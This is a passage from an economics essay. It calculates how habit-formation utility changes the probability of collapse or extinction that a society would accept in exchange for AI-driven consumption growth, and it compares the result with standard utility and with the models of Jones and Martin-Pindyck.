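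Campbell and Cochrane's rule keeps S constant only if consumption grows at its long-run average rate. Suppose it grows 3.5 percentage points a year faster, enough to double consumption relative to its old trend in 20 years. S then rises from 0.057 to about 0.092 within two years, and people enjoy being further above their habit than usual. This extra benefit is limited, because S cannot exceed 0.094, and it fades once growth returns to normal. The higher level of consumption remains, and γ determines how much people value it.

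### A doubling against a 20 percent fall

Several economists have modelled the trade-off between growth from AI and the risk of catastrophe, but none of their models seems to include habit. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, reviews recent work, including Jones's, and describes no model with habit. In Gan's own model, an AI company divides its computing power between customers, safety research and building more capable AI. In one scenario, doing safety research first reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. Gan does not say how much lost value a given reduction in risk is worth. Studies of AI and asset prices, such as Andrews and Farboodi's, also assume constant risk aversion when they estimate investors' beliefs.

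The figures below are new calculations from published formulas, not published results. They compare each of two outcomes with unchanged consumption. In the good outcome, consumption doubles permanently and habit keeps pace. For comparison, American GDP per person doubled over the past 40 years, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. In the bad outcome, consumption suddenly and permanently falls by 20 percent, about as much as American consumption fell in the Great Depression.

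If G is the total gain in utility from the good outcome and L is the total loss from the bad one, then

break-even probability = G / (G + L)

With γ = 2, standard utility is −1/C plus a constant. Doubling consumption from 1 to 2 raises utility by 0.5, and a fall to 0.8 lowers it by 0.25. The break-even probability of the fall is 0.5/0.75, or 67 percent. People with this utility would accept a two-in-three chance of another Great Depression, with no recovery, for a one-in-three chance of being twice as rich.

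Habit leaves the yearly gain at 0.5, measured in the same proportional units, but greatly increases the loss. Under the fixed-sensitivity rule, which keeps habit's sensitivity constant during the fall, log S drops by 3.69. If 13 percent of the remaining gap closes each year, the loss t years after the collapse is

1.25 × e^(3.69 × 0.87^t) − 1

The loss is 49 in the first year, almost a hundred times the yearly gain from doubling consumption. It shrinks to 9.4 in the fifth year and 2.6 in the tenth, and eventually settles at 0.25, the same as under standard utility. Campbell and Cochrane use a discount factor of 0.89, so each year counts 11 percent less than the one before. The gains then add up to 4.5 and the losses to 120, so the break-even probability is 3.7 percent.

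The table compares this result with others for the same gamble. The values of 3.5 and 6.4 come from disaster models, which explain share prices without assuming consumption habit.

| How people value consumption | Break-even probability (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard utility, γ = 2 | 67 |
| Standard utility, γ = 3.5 | 52 |
| Standard utility, γ = 6.4 | 29 |
| Standard utility, γ = 35 | 0.05 |
| Habit, fixed-sensitivity rule | 3.7 |
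| Habit, continuous rule | 0.004 |

The continuous rule, which updates habit's sensitivity throughout the fall, gives a chance of about 1 in 24,000. (The misprinted formula in Campbell and Cochrane's 2015 article would give 0.5 percent, over a hundred times too high.)

Standard utility with γ = 35 would be a poor replacement for habit because it captures the fear of loss but makes growth almost worthless. A person with these preferences would get half as much benefit from a 2 percent rise in consumption as from unlimited wealth. With habit, going from twice to ten times today's consumption is still a substantial gain, and it raises the break-even probability from 3.7 to 6.4 percent under the fixed-sensitivity rule. But when γ = 2, the total benefit from growth is finite, so no amount of growth would justify a risk above about 7 percent.

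Some simplifications matter little. Allowing for ordinary growth of 1.9 percent a year in every outcome lowers the break-even probability from 3.7 percent to 3.3, and calculating in months instead of years raises it to 4.4. The assumption that consumption doubles immediately matters more. If the doubling takes 20 years and S stays constant, the gain is worth much less today and the break-even probability drops to 1.5 percent. If S instead rises during those years, as Campbell and Cochrane's rule implies, the probability is about 3.3 percent. More than half of the benefit then comes from being further above habit than usual, rather than from the higher consumption itself.

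### The risk of standing still

The calculation also assumes that consumption is safe if society turns the gamble down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to this assumption in models of extinction. If dangerous technology already exists, faster progress can reduce risk by bringing protective technology sooner and by making society richer, and so willing to spend more on safety. They find that the growth rate with the least total risk is usually above zero and may be high. Below that rate, society can grow faster without giving up safety.

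The same objection applies to collapse, but it is easy to adjust for. If the same collapse already has probability q without faster growth, the extra risk worth accepting is (1 − q) times the original break-even probability. With q at 10 percent, a break-even probability of 3.7 percent becomes 3.3 percentage points of extra risk. The figures in the table are therefore close to the *added* risk that people would accept. There is no trade-off if faster growth reduces the risk of collapse.

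Treating the risk as a single gamble is also a simplification. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the danger builds up as the economy grows, and exponential growth in consumption adds a steady amount to the yearly risk of extinction. The same pattern could apply to collapse. Society would then have to keep deciding whether further consumption growth is worth the added risk, and its answer could change as it got richer.

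### Why a temporary shock matters so much

Under standard utility, a permanent 20 percent fall in consumption is bad because people are poorer forever. With habit, being poorer forever accounts for only about 2 percent of the total loss. Nearly all of the rest is the pain of consumption suddenly being close to habit, and 89 percent of the loss comes in the first five years.

The result therefore depends on how much people care about later years. A discount factor of 0.89 gives a year two decades from now less than a tenth of the weight of this year. Campbell and Cochrane chose it to match the safe interest rate, not to reflect how much a society ought to care about the future. With a factor of 0.98, that weight is about two-thirds, so the permanent gain from growth counts for much more. The break-even probability rises from 3.7 to 14 percent under the fixed-sensitivity rule, but is still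 only 0.02 percent under the continuous rule. Under standard utility, it is 67 percent whatever the discount factor, because the gain and the loss are both the same every year.

The emphasis on the first few years has the odd effect of making people reject some permanent gains in consumption. Suppose they could double their consumption from 100 to 200 now but knew that a 20 percent crash would later reduce it to 160, leaving them permanently 60 percent richer than at the start. With Campbell and Cochrane's parameters, they would turn down the offer if the crash was due within 22 years under the fixed-sensitivity rule, or within 80 years under the continuous rule.

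It is hard to imagine a country making that choice. Few people would stay poor for good to avoid a temporary shock that still left them much richer than before, even though losses are painful and may take years to get over.

### Other ways to set the numbers

The low break-even probabilities come from a model fitted to post-war America's smooth consumption. A γ of 0.7 fits Campbell and Cochrane's longer, more volatile record. With that γ and the same persistence and discount factor, the steady-state S is 0.077 and effective risk aversion is 9. The break-even probability for the same gamble is then 40 percent under the fixed-sensitivity rule and 29 percent under the continuous rule.

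The two rules nearly agree here because utility has a floor when γ is below one, which limits the loss in any one year however close consumption comes to habit. When γ is 2, there is no floor, and a single year with consumption close enough to habit can outweigh any benefit from growth. Share prices imply a γ below one in one period and above one in the other, so we can't tell from them whether utility has a floor.

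Another option is to keep γ at 2, raise the steady-state S, and make the sensitivity function constant at λ = 1/S − 1. The two rules then give identical answers, because λ doesn't change during the fall. With S = 0.3, log S drops by only 0.52 and the break-even probability is 44 percent. Even with S at 0.057, a constant λ gives a break-even probability of 3.7 percent under both rules. The 0.004 percent figure therefore comes from the square-root shape that Campbell and Cochrane gave λ to keep the interest rate steady.

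*Prudential Uncertainty Causes Time-Varying Risk Premiums* (Chen, 2012) already used a constant λ, in a model where people choose how much to save and firms choose how much to invest. In bad times, people are unsure how much they will soon need to save. Worse news would make them cut back sharply, and good news would let them spend again. Consumption therefore becomes more volatile when people are poor, and habit strengthens the effect, so the reward for bearing risk rises in bad times even though λ never changes. The model matches the average equity premium, its volatility and the way share prices forecast returns.

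Chen's results support a constant λ but not an S as high as 0.3. With post-war consumption, an S of 0.3 and a γ of 2 would allow a Sharpe ratio (the reward for each unit of risk) of at most 0.10, compared with about 0.5 in the data. Consumption is more volatile in the longer record, which raises the maximum to 0.22. The actual ratio in that record is roughly 0.3, which would be possible with an S of 0.2. The 44 percent figure therefore shows how sensitive the answer is, but it holds only if something besides habit, such as a risk of disaster, explains part of the equity premium.

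The habit rule that Christoffersen and colleagues used already allows for disasters. For the same gamble, it gives a break-even probability of 38 percent if risk aversion starts at its average and 13 percent of the rise in risk aversion disappears each year. If the fall is instead a very fast slide, with habit's sensitivity updated throughout, the break-even probability is 9 percent.

| Version | Effective risk aversion | Break-even, fixed-sensitivity rule (%) | Break-even, continuous rule (%) |
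|---|---|---|---|
| Habit, post-war data, γ = 2 | 35 | 3.7 | 0.004 |
| Habit, long record, γ = 0.7 | 9 | 40 | 29 |
| Habit with disasters, γ = 1 | 34 | 38 | 9 |
| Constant λ, S = 0.1, γ = 2 | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Constant λ, S = 0.2, γ = 2 | 10 | 33 | 33 |
| Constant λ, S = 0.3, γ = 2 | 7 | 44 | 44 |
| Standard utility, γ = 2 | 2 | 67 | 67 |

Effective risk aversion, γ/S, is a poor guide to these results. It is almost the same in the first and third rows, but the break-even probabilities differ by a factor of ten under one rule and about two thousand under the other. These probabilities depend on how habit responds to a fall of 20 percent, while γ/S describes only the response to a very small fall.

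The third row deserves more weight than the first because its parameters come from an economy where large, sudden falls happen. The disaster models without habit, which give 29 to 52 percent, are also closer to the third row than to the first.

The versions differ even more for larger falls. In this table, the reward is still the doubling, and both habit models use the fixed-sensitivity rule.

| Permanent fall in consumption | Standard utility, γ = 2 (%) | Habit, post-war data (%) | Habit with disasters (%) |
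|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 82 | 20 | 51 |
| 20 percent | 67 | 3.7 | 38 |
| 50 percent | 33 | 0.002 | 23 |

The choice of model version could matter more than the forecast in a decision about AI. If faster progress raised the chance of a 20 percent fall in consumption by 5 percentage points and otherwise doubled consumption, it would be worth the risk under either rule in every version in the larger table except the post-war habit model.

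### Booms and crashes

The calculations so far start from the steady state. Fast growth raises S, which lowers effective risk aversion and makes S less sensitive to surprises. A crash has the opposite effects. The next table repeats the original gamble from different starting points, using the post-war parameters and the fixed-sensitivity rule. Each doubling or fall is relative to consumption at the time.

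| Starting point | S | γ/S before the fall | γ/S after the fall | Break-even probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum S | 0.094 | 21 | 21 | 67 |
| Boom | 0.08 | 25 | 184 | 15 |
| Steady state | 0.057 | 35 | 1,400 | 3.7 |
| 20 years after a 20 percent crash | 0.045 | 44 | 4,000 | 1.7 |
| 10 years after | 0.023 | 88 | 51,000 | 0.25 |
| Just after | 0.0014 | 1,400 | 94 million | 0.0013 |

After two years of consumption growing 3.5 points faster than usual, a society that followed this model would accept a roughly 40 percent risk of collapse, about ten times as much as before the boom. If the collapse then happened, the society would become very cautious, though less so than after a crash from the steady state, because its consumption would have started further above habit.

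The last row probably understates the value of growth after a crash, because it assumes that S recovers at its usual pace regardless of growth. S is then so sensitive to consumption that a surprise rise of just 1 percent would cut effective risk aversion from 1,400 to about 850, so growth that ended the crisis quickly would be worth more. But even if a successful gamble doubled consumption and immediately returned S to normal, the break-even probability would only rise from 0.0013 percent to about 0.0025 percent.

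Under the continuous rule, the break-even probability from an S of 0.08 is 0.03 percent instead of 15 percent. At exactly the maximum S, it is 67 percent, as under the fixed-sensitivity rule, because λ is zero and S doesn't move. If S is just 0.00003 below the maximum, λ starts slightly above zero and grows during the fall, and the break-even probability is only about 0.4 percent. In practice, ordinary surprises would keep S from staying exactly at its maximum, so a boom would give almost no protection under this rule.

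### Does this describe people?

It is reasonable to think that people become more cautious after a crash, even if closeness to habit is not the cause. After the 2008 crash, the Italian bank clients whom Guiso and colleagues surveyed demanded much more compensation than before to take a bet with known odds.

The boldness during booms has much weaker support. It comes mainly from how habit moves when S is at its maximum. Someone with consumption of 100 then has a habit of 90.6. If their consumption suddenly falls to 80, their habit falls to 72.5, so they are immediately used to having a fifth less. At the steady state, the same loss lowers habit from 94.3 to just under 80. There is no obvious psychological reason why a boom should make people get used to a loss faster. If habit stayed at 90.6 after the loss, consumption would be more than ten units below it.

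Campbell and Cochrane needed habit to behave this way when S is at its maximum, to keep S from rising further. That is a reasonable way to complete a model of small surprises, but it is very little evidence of how people at the end of a long boom would react to losing a fifth of their consumption.

Meeuwis's household data also suggest much smaller changes in risk aversion than the model produces. In the model, a boom that takes S from its steady state to its maximum lowers effective risk aversion by about 40 percent and raises the acceptable risk of collapse from 3.7 to 67 percent.

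The pattern reverses in the model of Choi and colleagues, where changing one's consumption is costly. People would be most reluctant to gamble in quiet times and bolder in a crisis, when they already have to change how they live. Both models start from people's attachment to their present consumption, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether a crash should make society more or less willing to take risks.

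Better data on share prices might not settle the question because, as Campbell and Cochrane note, utility could include an extra term for total consumption that has no effect on prices. Suppose this term represents people's misery when the whole economy collapses, perhaps because they care about their neighbours. No investor can prevent the collapse by selling shares, so this misery doesn't affect share prices. But a government can affect the chance of collapse when it decides how fast to develop AI, and it should accept less risk if utility includes this term.

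## Can a collapse be worse than extinction, and should a planner accept that?

Asset prices can show how much more a dollar is worth after a collapse, but not the value of being alive, so comparing a collapse with extinction requires other evidence. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024, the published version of the 2023 working paper) uses estimates of the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from choices such as accepting a more dangerous job for higher pay.

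### Growth against extinction

Jones's utility function adds a constant, ū, to standard utility, and being dead counts as zero:

u(C) = ū + C^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Without the constant ū, utility would be negative at every level of consumption when γ is above one, implying that everyone would be better off dead. To find ū, Jones starts from a value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years to live. That is about $250,000 a year, or roughly six times average consumption. If today's consumption is set to 1 and γ = 2, ū must be 7 to give a year of life a utility of 6.

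Running the AI for longer brings growth at a rate g and a yearly chance δ of extinction. Continuing is worthwhile until a year of life is worth g/δ years' consumption. If growth is 10 percent a year and the risk is 1 percent a year, that threshold is ten. Under log utility (γ = 1), a year of life is worth 6 + log C, which rises so slowly that society accepts a total extinction risk of about one in three before reaching the threshold. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 7C − 1, which reaches ten when the total risk is 4 percent.

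If the yearly risk, δ, is 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio is five. A year of life is already worth six, so nobody with a γ of one or more would switch the AI on at all. Even with log utility, then, a small increase in δ can cut the time someone would run the AI from 40 years to zero.

Jones also uses a richer model, in which AI brings a single, immediate chance of extinction and consumption would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth taking in this model.

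| γ | 10 percent growth (%) | Infinite consumption (%) | 10 percent growth and half the death rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 | 93 | 57 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 29 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 27 |

With γ = 2, even infinite consumption would only raise the utility of a year from 6 to 7, so it hardly increases the acceptable risk. Longer lives increase it much more. Jones (2025) remarks in slides from November that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, whereas avoiding death from cancer gives a person more years to enjoy what they already have.

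An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, points out that Jones's simpler model allows no growth without AI. Adding ordinary growth of 2 percent a year makes the gamble less attractive. In the case where this change matters most, the best length of time to run the AI drops from 37 years to 15.

The same estimates of the value of life imply that society should spend a lot to reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

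Jones's model doesn't include a collapse, but its utility function can be used to evaluate one. With γ = 2, a permanent 20 percent fall in consumption lowers the utility of a year from 6 to 5.75, which is 4 percent of the loss from extinction. It also lowers the value of life from six years' consumption to 4.6. In this model, a collapse therefore makes people more willing to risk extinction. A society that had refused the AI with a 2 percent yearly risk would now accept it, because 4.6 is below the ratio of five.

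### Lives and consumption on one scale

If consumption falls far enough, utility drops below zero even without habit. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, work out how large a fall is as bad as death. If a life is worth s times a person's lifetime consumption, the share of consumption left after a fall that bad is

[1 + s(γ − 1)]^(1/(1−γ))

They use s = 7, the middle of a range of estimates from 3 to 10. Death is then as bad as losing 88 percent of consumption when γ = 2, 74 percent when γ = 3 and 64 percent when γ = 4. (The working paper gives figures equivalent to 73 percent for γ = 3 and 58 percent for γ = 4, which do not follow from its formula.) With Jones's ratio of six and γ = 2, the equivalent loss is 86 percent.

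This scale lets us compare a catastrophe that kills people with one that makes them poorer. With γ = 2, an event that kills a tenth of the population does more than six times as much harm as one that lowers everybody's consumption by a tenth. The deaths of 5 percent of people, roughly the toll of the 1918 influenza in Europe and the United States, are as bad as a 26 percent fall in everyone's consumption, which would be somewhat worse than the Great Depression.

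Martin and Pindyck then ask how much consumption people would permanently give up to remove each danger. With γ = 3, they would give up about 10 percent to prevent pandemics that come once in 50 years and kill 4 percent of people on average. They would give up about 23 percent to prevent economic contractions, which in the model are more frequent and average 12 percent. Each danger makes the other more harmful, because a further loss hurts more when people may already be poorer. The background risk of contractions accounts for about 40 percent of what people would give up to prevent pandemics.

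Preventing both is worth less than the two amounts added together, about 29 percent of consumption according to their formula. An earlier paper, *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015), showed that society should not necessarily prevent every catastrophe whose prevention would be worth the cost on its own. The same applies to AI, because a decision about how fast to develop it changes the risks of collapse and extinction together. Adding up two separate assessments could therefore give the wrong answer.

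Estimates of the value of life come from people facing small risks, and they give strange results when applied to everybody at once. Martin and Pindyck calculate that at s = 7 the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion, which is nearly four times the present value of American GDP over the next 40 years and more than any society could pay. Using the estimates for a small chance of extinction is more reasonable, since each person then faces only a small chance of death. But Jones notes that many people regard a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, while these calculations treat the two as equally bad.

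### A 20 percent fall with habit

Habit changes the value of a year of life as well as the loss from a collapse. If habit is external, it depends on other people's consumption, so it doesn't rise when one person takes a dangerous job for higher pay. At the steady state, each extra 1 percent of that person's consumption widens the gap between consumption and habit by 17.5 percent. A year of life valued at six years' consumption is therefore worth 6 × 17.5, or 105, in units where a gradual doubling of everybody's consumption is worth 0.5 a year. Extinction means losing 105 of these units a year.

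With Campbell and Cochrane's discount factor, extinction causes a total loss of 957 units, compared with 120 for a sudden and permanent 20 percent fall in consumption under the fixed-sensitivity rule. For a person now alive, the collapse is therefore 13 percent as bad as extinction, and no single year after it is worse than being dead.

Under the continuous rule, the loss in the first year is about 85,000 units. Life is worse than death for the first six and a half years, and the total loss is 114 times the loss from extinction. (The misprinted formula in Campbell and Cochrane's 2015 article would put the total at 91 percent of the loss from extinction.) Adding up the losses continuously instead of once a year lowers the two results to 10 percent and about 60 times.

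The next table gives the yearly calculation for the other versions of utility too. The last column shows the sudden, permanent fall in consumption that would be exactly as bad as extinction.

| How people value consumption | Loss from a 20 percent fall (% of the loss from extinction) | Fall as bad as extinction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard utility, γ = 1 | 3.7 | Over 99 |
| Standard utility, γ = 2 | 4.2 | 86 |
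| Habit, post-war data, fixed-sensitivity rule | 13 | 30 |
| Habit, post-war data, continuous rule | 11,400 | 14 |
| Habit, long record, fixed-sensitivity rule | 1.5 | None |
| Habit, long record, continuous rule | 2.4 | None |
| Habit with disasters, fixed-sensitivity rule | 0.6 | Over 99 |
| Habit with disasters, continuous rule | 3.4 | Over 99 |

A 20 percent fall is worse than extinction in only one version, which combines the post-war parameters, the continuous rule and a square-root sensitivity function λ. With the same parameters and a constant λ, the answer is 13 percent under both rules.

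Habit makes an extra dollar more valuable to an individual, so a year of life valued at six years' consumption is worth more utility, and extinction is a larger loss. The low figures in the last four rows therefore do not mean that a collapse hurts less with habit than without it. In the long record, γ is 0.7 and utility has a floor, so even losing all consumption would be a much smaller loss than dying. That is as hard to believe as the 14 percent in the fourth row, because people need food to live.

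The 13 percent figure also depends on the value of life. It rises to 25 percent if a year of life is worth three years' consumption, the low end of the range Martin and Pindyck report, and falls to 7.5 percent if it is worth ten years' consumption.

### Should a planner believe it?

In economics, a planner is an imaginary decision-maker who chooses what is best for everyone. A planner who accepted the continuous rule with post-war parameters would risk human extinction to avoid another Great Depression. Under that rule, the average disaster in Barro and Ursúa's data, a 22 percent fall in consumption, would be worse than extinction if it were sudden, and a slower fall could leave consumption even closer to habit.

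History contradicts this version of the model. According to the rule, for about four years after a sudden 20 percent fall in consumption, people would regard the rest of their lives as worse than death. American consumption fell by about that much in the Depression, and the great majority of people wanted to go on living.

The fixed-sensitivity rule avoids that conclusion but is hard to reconcile with evidence on how people value their lives. Suppose a person consumes $100,000 a year at the steady state and values a year of life at $600,000. The rule implies that after a sudden 20 percent fall in everybody's consumption, this person would value a year of life at only about $130, because each dollar would matter so much more to them. Even a surprise fall of 2 percent, a fairly ordinary recession, would halve the dollar value of life.

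Estimates suggest that the value people place on their lives rises with income much less than the habit model predicts. Martin and Pindyck cite research in which people who are 1 percent richer value their lives about 0.5 or 0.6 percent more. In the habit model, someone who gets 1 percent richer while habit stays fixed should value life about 35 percent more. Campbell and Cochrane could reply that richer groups have higher habits, which lowers the predicted difference between groups to about 2 percent, but that is still more than three times the estimate. The same evidence is also a problem for Jones, since standard utility with γ = 2 predicts about 2 percent too. Louis Kaplow has shown that such a weak response is inconsistent with any γ above one, and Jones's caution about extinction depends on γ being above one.

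A planner also has to decide whose losses to count. Extinction prevents all later births, whereas most of the extra pain that habit adds to a collapse ends within a decade. With a discount factor of 0.98, the collapse is 3 percent as bad as extinction under the fixed-sensitivity rule and about 21 times as bad under the continuous rule. If the planner discounts the future by less than about 0.1 percent a year, extinction is worse under either rule.

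Even this overstates how bad the collapse would be, because external habit depends on what everyone used to consume. A child born the year after the collapse would be assigned a habit based on a standard of living the child had never known.

### What prices leave out

Even a model of habit that fitted share prices perfectly would not reveal how bad a collapse is for society, because utility can include a term for the economy's total consumption that leaves prices unchanged. Campbell and Cochrane write this term as v(Cᵃ):

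utility = (C − X)^(1−γ) / (1 − γ) + v(Cᵃ)

No investor can change total consumption, so the term v drops out of the stochastic discount factor, even if it also depends on past total consumption. Such a term could cancel all the extra pain that habit causes after a collapse. With external habit and the post-war parameters, a 20 percent fall would then be only a quarter of one percent as bad as extinction. A different term could make the same fall twice as bad as extinction, and investors would pay the same price for every share, bond and option in either case.

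Jones's constant ū has no effect on prices either. Wages in dangerous jobs can still provide evidence about ū, because people make choices that affect their own chance of dying. Hardly anyone's choices noticeably affect total consumption, so no similar evidence exists for v.

Campbell and Cochrane implicitly assumed that v is zero when they inferred important welfare costs from the equity premium in 1995. Ian Martin made a similar inference in 2008, when he showed how to use the ratio of consumption to wealth and a few preference parameters to estimate what people would pay to remove all uncertainty about consumption. Martin and Pindyck report estimates from this method of 14 to 25 percent of consumption. These estimates are useful, but they rest on the same assumption, that people care about the whole economy only through their own consumption.

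Prices show how much an investor would pay to avoid slightly more exposure to a collapse. That is the right figure for designing a pension fund, but not for deciding how much risk of collapse a society should accept.

### Habit as a spillover

External habit creates another difference between what individuals want and what is good for everyone. When one household spends more, it slightly raises the standard by which others will judge their consumption. The household ignores this harm to others, but a planner would count it.

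Campbell and Cochrane calculated the value of extra consumption to society with this harm included. Near the steady state, it is a nearly constant fraction of the value to an individual. Far from the steady state, the fraction is smaller because habit responds more strongly to consumption. After a collapse, an individual's willingness to pay for a little more consumption therefore overstates its value to society by more than usual. The calculation covers only very small changes in consumption, and Ljungqvist and Uhlig's work on destroying consumption shows that large changes can have very different effects.

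The spillover matters even more for extinction. At the steady state, an individual would give up 1 percent of consumption for life to avoid a single 1-in-600 chance of dying. If everybody gave up 1 percent gradually, habits would adjust and each person would lose much less, so a planner who trusted the model should accept that cut to avoid a 1-in-10,500 chance of extinction. A permanent doubling of consumption would justify a 7.7 percent chance of extinction under standard utility with γ = 2, but only about 0.5 percent with external habit. Habit therefore makes growth a poor reason to risk extinction, whichever rule the planner applies to a collapse.

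These results change if habit is internal. In that case, a worker who takes a dangerous job gets used to the higher pay, so six years' consumption is worth less utility and extinction is a smaller loss. Under the fixed-sensitivity rule, the collapse becomes 24 percent as bad as extinction instead of 13 percent.

A planner could also misread the evidence by treating the six years' consumption as a gradual gain shared by everyone. Studies of dangerous jobs compare workers with one another and don't track a whole society getting richer. With this mistake, a year of life would be worth 6 units instead of 105, and the collapse would seem more than twice as bad as extinction even under the fixed-sensitivity rule.

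### The case for counting dread

A planner still has good reason to count people's dislike of sudden loss. People pay a lot for insurance against crashes, and the Italian bank clients became much more cautious after 2008. Campbell and Cochrane observe that people's reported well-being often seems to depend more on recent changes in consumption than on its level. If people experience losses this way, a planner who judges a collapse by standard utility leaves out most of the harm.

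Anyone who uses standard utility to judge a collapse also assumes that v is zero, with no more evidence for it, so the argument about v is not a reason to prefer standard utility. Setting v to zero is at least simple, and it keeps planners from adding a term just to get the answer they want.

People in the model already know that they will get used to having less, and their choices allow for it, so their dread doesn't come from failing to take a longer view. A planner can still reasonably give later years more weight, especially on behalf of people who are not yet alive, without denying that the early years are painful.

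Evidence from ordinary recessions and small bets supports the claim that people strongly dislike losing a few percent of their consumption, but not the claim that losing 20 percent is worse than death.

A planner who wants to keep habit could therefore limit the loss by counting no year after a collapse as worse than being dead. Under the continuous rule, this makes the 20 percent fall 64 percent as bad as extinction instead of 114 times as bad. The break-even probability for the earlier gamble, a doubling of consumption against a 20 percent fall, rises from 0.004 percent to 0.7 percent. Under the fixed-sensitivity rule, the limit makes no difference, and the break-even probability stays at 3.7 percent.
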